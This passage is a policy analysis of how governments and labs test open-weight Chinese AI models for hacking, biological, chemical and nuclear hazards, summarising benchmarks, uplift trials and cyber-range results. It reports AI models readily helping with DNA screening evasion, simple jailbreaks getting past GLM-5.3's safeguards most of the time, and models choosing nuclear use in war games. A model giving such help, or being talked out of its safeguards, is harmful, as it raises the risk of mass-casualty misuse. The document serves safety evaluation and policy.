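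The low cost of the attacks is itself worrying. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although more attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

K3 was the first Chinese model that UK AISI assessed separately, according to Just Security. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, better than GLM-5.2, but never achieved the benchmark's most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

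GLM-5.3 overtook K3 within weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in hacking so far. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* in The Straits Times.

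The Anthropic researchers found a smaller difference. In their tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has pushed for restrictions on Chinese models, so it's useful that others have tested GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once and refused none of them.

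### How far behind the Chinese models are

These estimates range from four to eight months, partly because the V4 Pro estimate (eight months) is for general ability and the GLM-5.2 estimate (four months) is for hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee argued in November 2026 that officials could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind, particularly in cybersecurity, and CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 support that argument.

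The gap may have widened again since then. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that tighter limits on renting chips abroad and better defences against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. It also cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by six to seven months.

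A Chinese model's lag behind the American frontier measures how long defenders have to prepare, but it is a poor guide to whether the model is dangerous. If the frontier advances quickly, a new Chinese model can be further behind than its predecessor was and still be better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model.

### Hazards missing from the evaluations

None of these government evaluations, as published, measured whether a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or whether it could copy itself to other computers.

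CAISI came closest to testing for these capabilities when it asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. It scored how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. A model that confidently gave useless instructions would therefore look as dangerous as one that gave correct instructions. The report contains no equivalent test for chemical weapons, nuclear weapons or self-replication. The science benchmarks include some biology and chemistry, but solving olympiad problems is weak evidence that a model could give practical help with a weapon.

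The V4 Pro report has no test of weapons assistance or self-replication either, and the main findings on DeepSeek in 2025 include no such result. The K3 assessment and UK AISI's comparison cover only hacking, and UK AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its comparison.

Hacking is the easiest of these hazards to test because a computer can check whether an attack worked, whereas an expert has to judge advice about a pathogen. Governments may also have tested Chinese models for weapons capabilities and kept the results secret, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker.

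## Tests for biological and chemical weapons assistance

CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's answers about biology were correct, but other organisations have marked Chinese models' answers. Biological tests range from multiple-choice questions to an eight-week trial in a working laboratory. Tests that more closely resemble real laboratory work have covered fewer models.

The broadest public results on Chinese models come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the American developer's first open-weight model, Beam, with twelve others, including eight from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Reflection AI wanted to show that Beam was no more dangerous than models people could already download, so high scores for the Chinese models suited the company. Independent confirmation of those scores would be useful.

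### Knowledge questions

The cheapest test is a list of questions with known answers. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, from the American non-profit SecureBio, has 200 questions on routine laboratory biology. Each comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Because n statements allow 2ⁿ possible selections, a model guessing at random would be right about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

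Kimi K3 got 59.3 per cent of these questions right. The median expert scored below 33 per cent on questions matched to their own field.

SecureBio's World-Class Biology test has 96 written-answer questions about research problems that require rare expertise. K3 scored 47.9 per cent, while biologists with doctorates averaged below 14 per cent. Three AI models marked the answers by majority vote. All three were among the thirteen models that Reflection AI was testing, so they may have favoured answers that resembled their own.

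High scores on these tests show that a model knows a lot of biology, but not that it can help someone build a biological weapon. A low score is more informative, because a model that doesn't understand ordinary molecular biology is unlikely to guide anyone through a weapons project. But Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers on the multiple-choice tests, so some low scores may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge.

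### Laboratory troubleshooting

Experiments often fail for reasons that textbooks don't mention, and biologists learn to fix them through practice. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about such problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that when the test came out in 2025, the best model scored 43.8 per cent and virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialisms. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything they liked, but could not ask colleagues or use a language model, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

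Reflection AI used a newer version and left out the 172 questions that need images, which left 107. It also used SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions about laboratory work on pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons. The table gives the scores it reported for Chinese models on all four tests, in per cent:

| Test | Human experts | Chinese open-weight models |
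|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Median below 33 | Kimi K3 59.3; Qwen 3.8 Max 59.0; DeepSeek V4 Flash 47.7 |
| World-Class Biology | Mean below 14 | Kimi K3 47.9; Qwen 3.8 Max 43.4; DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.2; GLM-5.3 37.5 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 21.1 | GLM-5.2 56.4; DeepSeek V4 Pro 52.0; Kimi K3 50.5; Kimi K2.6 50.5 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Median below 31 | GLM-5.2 60.7; Kimi K3 60.0; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 60.0; Qwen 3.8 Max 60.0 |

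Even the weakest of the thirteen models scored 48.3 per cent on the pathogen test, well above the experts. The top five scored within a percentage point of each other, so the test no longer distinguishes between the leading models.

The virology results also show that a model's hacking scores are a poor guide to its biology capabilities. GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than its predecessor, GLM-5.2, but did worse on the virology test. A government that tested only hacking could therefore rank the two models wrongly for biological risk.

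Troubleshooting questions are closer to practical work than textbook questions, but they still give the model a clear, technical description of the problem. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details matter, or may not notice that anything is wrong. The virology test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures skills that a weapons project would need without testing weapons work directly.

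### Agent tasks with biological software

An agent task gives a model software and a job to complete. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, gave eight models three jobs that represent steps towards obtaining a dangerous DNA sequence:

- Fragment design: planning short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join together.
- Screening evasion: disguising a sequence from the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.
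- Robot control: writing a program that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues hired biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience who could also program in Python. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.33 on fragment design, 0.22 on screening evasion and 0.20 on robot control. In the same order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75, 0.44 and 0.73, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 0.76, 0.57 and 0.57.

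Three recent American models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, refused every request for help evading screening, while the two Chinese models refused almost nothing. These results reflect the models' safeguards more than their ability, but someone who downloaded Kimi K2.5 would not even have had to remove its safeguards to get this kind of help.

The experts scored low partly because the test required them to write code. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally use a dedicated design program, and some experts lost marks for programming mistakes. The comparison therefore makes the models look better than they would against experts using their usual tools.

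Laboratory experiments give the robot task some support. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a physical robot while a human assistant supplied photographs of the equipment and passed on error messages. The robot assembled a harmless piece of DNA correctly in all three experiments. Automation may therefore reduce the need for manual skill, at least in steps that a robot can do.

Reflection AI ran the first two tasks on newer models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in every attempt at fragment design, and K3 got the highest score for screening evasion, 46.2 per cent. But each task used only ten DNA sequences, and nobody ordered DNA to test whether a supplier would block the order. The same three AI models graded the screening task, and Reflection AI scored it differently from Liu and colleagues, so the small gap between K3's score and K2.5's does not show that K3 is only slightly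 better.

### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. They can question a model for hours, follow up on vague answers, and judge whether its advice would work and save a real attacker time. This can reveal weaknesses that fixed questions miss, such as combining steps badly despite giving good advice about each one.

Developers of closed models rely on expert red-teaming. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists it alongside virology tasks, tests of screening evasion and a trial with people. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with a weapon, so it released the model with stronger protections.

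Red-teaming is hard to repeat because another group of experts might ask different questions and reach a different verdict. It also doesn't show what the attacker could have done without the model unless it includes a comparison group. According to Chan and colleagues, the American research organisation RAND included one in an early exercise and found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and those written without one. The models of that period were much weaker than today's.

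Experts usually publish their conclusions but not the conversations with the model, because a transcript containing accurate weapons advice would be dangerous. Outsiders therefore have to trust the experts' judgment.

### Trials on computers and on paper

A controlled trial measures uplift directly by comparing people given a model with people who have none. Zhang and colleagues did this with 57 people who had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. One group could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

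The models greatly improved novices' scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for those without. On the pathogen test, the scores were 41.3 and 10.4 per cent. Novices with models also outscored the experts on both tests.

Zhang and colleagues describe the overall effect as making novices 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a little more than threefold.

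On most of the tests, the models did better alone than the novices did with their help. People ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions. About 90 per cent of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial that included a Chinese model. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists had already reconstructed. Ten used K3 and ten used Beam. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work.

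The K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but most of that difference came from one K3 user who scored 56. Without that person, the K3 average falls to about 1.1. Eight of the ten K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support this, because it had no comparison group working without a model. Ten people are also too few to rule out that the models help a small share of users. If one user in ten could make substantial progress, that would matter for a model that anyone can download. The trial is better evidence that most untrained people cannot produce a usable plan in an afternoon.

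### The randomised laboratory trial

The best evidence about physical laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). They worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

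Nobody taught them any techniques beyond laboratory safety. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to do five tasks:

1. Measure small volumes of liquid accurately.
2. Grow human cells and keep them alive.
3. Assemble pieces of DNA.
4. Produce a harmless virus that biologists use to carry genes into cells.
5. Measure a quantity of RNA.

The preregistered main outcome was completion of the second, third and fourth tasks. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

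The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20 in 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28 could with a language model, but the interval runs from 15 to 52. Language models may therefore have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate.

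This uncertainty arises mainly because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on complete beginners, but not against a moderate one.

### Whether test scores predict real help

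Models do far better than experts on written tests, yet they did not clearly help novices in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests exaggerate how useful models are to novices. Experts write the test questions using the right terms and details, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching someone, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

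One reason not to take comfort from the trial is that the participants didn't use the models well. They had four hours of training, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem on computer tasks, where models alone usually did better than the people they were helping. People may improve with practice, but those who used the models most in the laboratory did no better at growing cells, so more use alone is not enough.

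Models have also improved since the trial, which used American models from mid-2025 without their safety filters. Models of that period averaged 41.1 per cent on the pathogen test on their own. All thirteen open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored above 48 per cent on a later version of the test. The two versions may differ in difficulty, but a person can probably now download a model that answers questions on the subject more accurately than those the trial used.

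A deeper disagreement is about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. An analysis described by Chan and colleagues argues that its importance is overstated and that trials of this kind understate the risk. It reported that current frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. However, accurate instructions don't show that a beginner could follow them, which is what the laboratory trial tested.

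The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training. Chan and colleagues think someone with university-level training in biology may gain more than a novice, because they can ask precise questions and spot mistakes. Such a person is also a more plausible attacker. A trial of trained people using current models would be more useful to a government than another set of questions, and it could include an open-weight model.

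For now, written tests are most useful for identifying models that are unlikely to be dangerous. If a model fails them even when testers try hard to bring out its abilities, it probably can't help much in a laboratory either. The leading Chinese models don't fail these tests, so the tests can't show whether those models are dangerous.

### Chemical weapons

There is much less public evidence on chemistry than on biology. Reflection AI ran six tests of biological ability, a test of refusals and a trial with people, but only one test specific to chemical weapons. That test was the 408-question chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which is multiple choice with four options per question. GLM-5.3 scored 78.2 per cent, GLM-5.2 77.5, K3 77.0 and Beam 62.4. Guessing would give 25.

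The software measures the probability the model gives to each of the letters A to D and takes the highest, rather than asking the model to write an answer. The model therefore can't refuse, which is useful for testing ability, but it also can't reason through a problem first. The questions are public, so some models may have seen them in training. They also leave out information their authors considered too sensitive to publish. Reflection AI gives no expert score for comparison, so it is hard to say whether 78 per cent is impressive.

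This evidence shows that the leading Chinese models know a good deal of relevant chemistry. A screener could not tell from it whether the models can give practical help, because it includes no equivalent of the virology test or the laboratory trial.

Research on ordinary chemistry suggests that tests of AI agents would be feasible. Chan and colleagues describe two systems built on GPT-4, ChemCrow and Coscientist, that planned chemical reactions and carried them out with laboratory robots. They also report that researchers redirected a drug-discovery model to propose tens of thousands of toxic molecules within hours. Proposing a molecule is much easier than making, storing and using it, so we can infer little from this result about how many people could produce a weapon.

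Developers often group biological and chemical hazards under one heading, which can hide a lack of chemistry tests. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a programming model under Meta's safety policy, has a chapter on chemical and biological risks, but the chapter describes tests only in two areas of biology.

### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic divides chemical and biological capability into two levels. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist, while CB-2 concerns new ones.

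Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to refer to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under version 3.3 of the policy, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet because a model could speed up a team's work considerably without replacing its best scientist.

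Anthropic's recent models fall between the two levels. The company treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it the same protections as Opus 5. It judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

The second judgement is harder. In June, Anthropic also placed the earlier Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the revised wording, a model can give such help and still fall below CB-2.

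*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the public evidence, notes that the Mythos 5.1 assessment depends heavily on tests involving people. As far as the reviewers know, the newest automated test for CB-2 dates from May 2026. Tests with people are more realistic, but a government would struggle to repeat them for every new model.

Meta's labels resemble Anthropic's but mean different things. Meta's CB1 covers medium-impact chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and its CB2 covers high-impact biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled people. An attempt to recreate a known but very dangerous pathogen could fall under Meta's CB2 and Anthropic's CB-1. A government that accepted developers' own ratings would have to check what each label meant.

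Reflection AI doesn't use fixed levels of this kind. It rated Beam's biological and chemical risk "Limited" because the model adds little to what comparable open-weight models can already do. Under its own policy, Meta made a similar argument for its programming model, which did no better than open models, including one from Alibaba. American companies therefore already justify releasing their own weights partly by comparison with Chinese models.

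Nobody has published a comparable rating for K3 or GLM-5.3 based on a test of the full range of hazards, but their scores make it reasonable to ask whether the models have reached CB-1.

### Biological design tools

All these tests are for language models. Some biological design tools predict the shape of a protein or the effect of a mutation, and others propose new protein or gene sequences. These tools can't take the Virology Capabilities Test because they don't answer questions.

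A language model can explain a laboratory method to a beginner, whereas a design tool is mainly useful to someone who already knows what to ask for and how to test the result. Design tools therefore matter most for new weapons, the subject of Anthropic's second level. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has confirmed in a laboratory that a new human pathogen designed by AI works. Researchers have used the genetic models Evo and Evo 2 to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, though they based these on an existing virus.

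Screening rules written for large language models could easily miss such tools. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion units of DNA. The usual formula for estimating training compute gives 6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. This is less than a quarter of the European threshold for heavier duties and about one forty-sixth of the threshold in Romney's bill, even though that bill expressly covered models designed for biology.

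Country of origin would also be a poor guide. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The surveyors examined 57 of the most advanced and considered some potentially dangerous. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source, and the potentially dangerous tools were no less accessible than the others.

Evo 2's developers tried to reduce the risk by leaving viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained the published model on some of the omitted data, which gave it a modest ability to recognise virus variants that evade immunity. Testers therefore need to check what a design tool can do after further training, as they do with an open-weight language model.

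Language models are also making these tools easier to use. Chan and colleagues report that Claude designed new proteins without human direction and that the proteins worked in laboratory experiments. A language model and a design tool might each look harmless when tested separately, but a language model that can operate the tool could let a less skilled person use it. Liu and colleagues list the use of biological design models among the skills that future agent tests should cover.

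## Tests for nuclear hazards

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 have public biology scores but no public nuclear scores. The US government tests AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge in private. UK AISI has published results for an attack on simulated industrial equipment, which is relevant to power stations but is not a nuclear test. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model could interfere with the command of nuclear weapons.

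### Three hazards under one word

Bills and safety policies use "nuclear" for several dangers. One is help with building a nuclear weapon or a radiological device. A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting atoms and needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas a radiological device, or dirty bomb, uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Another danger is an attack on a nuclear plant, most likely through the computers that control its equipment. The last is interference with the command of nuclear weapons or with the warning systems that detect incoming missiles.

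A physicist could judge a model's advice on weapon design, but testing an attack on a plant takes hackers and control engineers. A model could be good at one and useless at the other. The main definitions cover the three dangers unevenly:

| Definition | Building a device | Attacks on plants | Command and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney's 2024 bill | Nuclear and radiological | Only as a cyber threat | Only as a cyber threat |
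| Latta's amendment | Nuclear and radiological | Yes, as critical infrastructure | Not named |
| Gottheimer's bill, as reported | Radiological | Only as a cyberattack | Only as a cyberattack |
| EU Code of Practice | Nuclear and radiological | Only as a cyberattack | Only as a cyberattack |

Latta's text does not define critical infrastructure. The US government's usual list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors includes nuclear reactors, materials and waste, but has no sector for the command of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, lists the spread of nuclear and radiological weapons as one risk and escalation between militaries that use AI in a crisis as another.

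Developers' published risk ratings now provide little information about nuclear hazards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, the company's only thresholds for specific weapons were for chemical and biological ones, though it also set a broader threshold for models that could automate whole research teams in fields such as weapons development. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and self-improvement. The companies may still be testing for nuclear knowledge, but a government that relied on these ratings would not learn the results.

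### Why tests of weapon design are secret

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or about producing the nuclear material inside them, is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. This applies no matter who produced the information, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home could create Restricted Data without seeing a secret document. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

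The rule's limits are unclear. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after others printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. It is even less clear how the rule applies to text written by a language model.

A hard question about nuclear weapon design is useful as a test only if somebody knows the right answer, which may be Restricted Data. Marking a model's answer correct also discloses that the design would work. Only people with security clearances can therefore write and grade these questions, and they have to do it on classified computers. No comparable secrecy law covers biology, which is one reason SecureBio can publish its scores. The public benchmark behind the chemistry scores for K3 and GLM-5.3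 also covers biology and hacking, but not nuclear weapons.

Because some test questions are secret, an open-weight model is easier to test than a hosted one. Officials can copy K3's weights onto a classified machine and ask it any question, including classified ones. They could not send the same questions to a model that runs only on Moonshot's servers, because the questions would reveal what American weapons designers consider important.

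Secrecy also limits who can screen models. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to assess nuclear risk, but France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and most European governments have no nuclear weapons designers to consult. They would have to rely on France, the United States or Britain, or use only test questions that are safe to publish.

### The National Nuclear Security Administration and the Anthropic classifier

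The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, has staff with the security clearances needed for nuclear tests of AI models. It began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its experts tried to get dangerous information out of the models. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published what the models got right.

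The public does have figures for a by-product of this work, a classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025. It is a separate AI system that reads conversations with Claude and labels them as harmless or worrying, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two sides built it without sharing their secrets:

1. After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that Anthropic's staff could see.
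2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. This spared it from handing over users' conversations.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

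If the classifier's only mistakes were missing 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts, then harmful prompts made up about 73 per cent (3.8 / 5.2) of the total. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300, so perhaps 80 or 90 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3 or 4 per cent.

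That matters because almost everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear topics is harmless. If 100 out of 100,000 such conversations were dangerous and the false alarm rate were 1 per cent, the classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones and flag about 1,000 innocent ones. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, it saw false alarms because news from the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running.

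This filter looks like a useful safeguard, but it does not test what a model knows. Its accuracy figures measure how well it spots dangerous conversations, so they would be the same even if Claude knew nothing about weapons. An American company hosting K3 could run something similar if Anthropic or the NNSA shared it, but like other filters, it would not come with a downloaded model.

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on nuclear and radiological threats could themselves be hazardous, and says the Forum will release material only after experts have reviewed it. The public evidence on weapon design shows that the NNSA tested Claude and how it did so, but not how much relevant knowledge Claude had, and it includes no result for a Chinese model.

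### Simulated attacks on industrial equipment

Much more information about control systems is public. Engineers distinguish ordinary office computers from operational technology, the computers that open valves, run pumps and read sensors. An attacker usually has to get through the office computers to reach the operational technology.

UK AISI has a cyber range called "Cooling Tower" that simulates such an attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the range has seven steps, compared with 32 for the corporate network on which UK AISI tested K3, but has proved harder to finish.

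Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to complete the industrial-equipment cyber range in April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the office-computer part of the range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed for the same reason, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in three of ten attempts, the first success by any model. Ten attempts are too few to say how reliable the model is, since a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent could plausibly produce three successes.

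The models that failed got stuck at the ordinary hacking stage, so a model could get better at attacking industrial equipment just by getting better at breaking into office networks. Screeners should therefore rerun the industrial test if a model's general hacking score rises sharply.

NIST lists no Cooling Tower result in the joint assessment of K3. K3 would probably have failed, because it finished the corporate network once in ten attempts, while the version of Mythos Preview that failed Cooling Tower had finished it three times. GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than K3, so it would be a more interesting model to test. No post title on UK AISI's *Blog* up to 26 October 2026 announces a newer Cooling Tower result for any model.

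### From a simulation to a real plant

Cooling Tower differs greatly from a real nuclear power station. Like the simulated corporate network, it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, though UK AISI is building new ranges with active defences.

A nuclear plant has protections that the simulation leaves out. Operators commonly separate safety systems from office networks, sometimes with hardware that lets data flow only outwards. Many older reactors rely on analogue equipment that hackers cannot reach through a computer, and staff can shut a reactor down by hand. An attacker would also need to understand the particular plant. Causing a power cut is much easier than releasing radiation, so a test that treated the two as equal would exaggerate the danger.

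Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reported in August that hackers had changed water pressure in some towns, and that officials had told residents to boil their water as a precaution. An attack on a local power plant in Britain had no effect on the country's wider supply. These cases suggest caution about both dismissing and overstating the risk, because attackers are reaching control systems, but the damage was limited and none of the cases involved a reactor.

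More realistic test sites exist, though researchers have used them mainly to improve defences. The *AI Driven Cybersecurity Framework* (2026) describes METL, an American facility that reproduces conditions in a sodium-cooled reactor. It has pumps, industrial controllers, separate office and control networks, and test vessels that operate at up to 1,200°F (about 650°C). Another option is Asherah, a simulated nuclear power plant that the University of São Paulo developed with money from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear AMRC, a British research centre, describes a team that fed Asherah false readings for reactor pressure, temperature and coolant level to test whether a detection system would notice them.

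A government could instead ask a language model to carry out the attack. Asherah would suit this test because it is software, so a mistake would not damage any equipment. The test would show whether a model that can break into a control system can also work out how to attack a reactor, which Cooling Tower cannot measure.

### Command and early warning

No public capability test covers the command of nuclear weapons, because command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, they differ from country to country, and a realistic copy would be a guide to attacking the real thing. A military could run such tests on its own systems, and would have good reason to keep the tests secret.

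General hacking tests are the nearest substitute. A model that cannot get through a small undefended company network is very unlikely to get into a missile command system, so a low score is reassuring, but screeners can conclude much less from a high score.

Researchers have also run war games in which language models make decisions for countries in a crisis, and in some runs the models chose to use nuclear weapons. These games measure a model's judgement once somebody has put it in charge, not whether it could interfere with weapons from outside. The Federation of American Scientists recommends evaluating AI systems as people use them, not just models in isolation, and this seems right for military use. A defence ministry can keep an unreliable model out of its own command centre without import screening, whichever country the model comes from, but it cannot make that choice for another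 nuclear power.

### Fissile material and the priorities of screening

Getting advice has never been the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they had a credible design within three years. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a copy of a WIRED article, similarly notes that the science is old and that North Korea built the bomb without help from a chatbot.

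The scarce ingredient in a nuclear weapon is fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount from which someone could make a weapon. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and enriching uranium takes an industrial plant with specialised machines. Producing plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to separate it from the spent fuel. These are large, expensive projects that other governments watch for, and states guard the material that already exists. A small group with only a laptop and a language model would still face all of these obstacles.

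The main barrier to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material and equipment undetected, so testing for weapon design is a lower priority than testing for biology when anyone can download the model. Someone who wants to misuse biology may be able to start with ordered DNA and ordinary laboratory equipment, so better advice would help them more. Testers with security clearances also have limited time, and they would do better to spend some of it checking whether a model helps with producing fissile material, buying controlled equipment unnoticed or evading inspections.

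The argument is weaker for governments. A state that already has uranium and engineers could use a capable model to solve problems faster, and with an open-weight model it could do so on its own computers without a provider noticing. The NNSA could estimate how much time this would save, but it would not publish the estimate.

The case for testing is also weaker for dirty bombs. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources all over the world, and some go missing. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, scavengers opened a source from an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated, without a bomb or any intent to harm. Such material is easier to get than plutonium, and a dirty bomb takes less technical knowledge to build than a nuclear weapon, so a model may add little here either. The likely death toll is also far below that of a nuclear explosion or a pandemic.

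For a government with limited staff, an industrial cyber range would be the most useful addition to the standard tests for every leading open-weight model. It needs no classified answer key, a computer can score it, and it covers water and electricity systems as well as nuclear plants.

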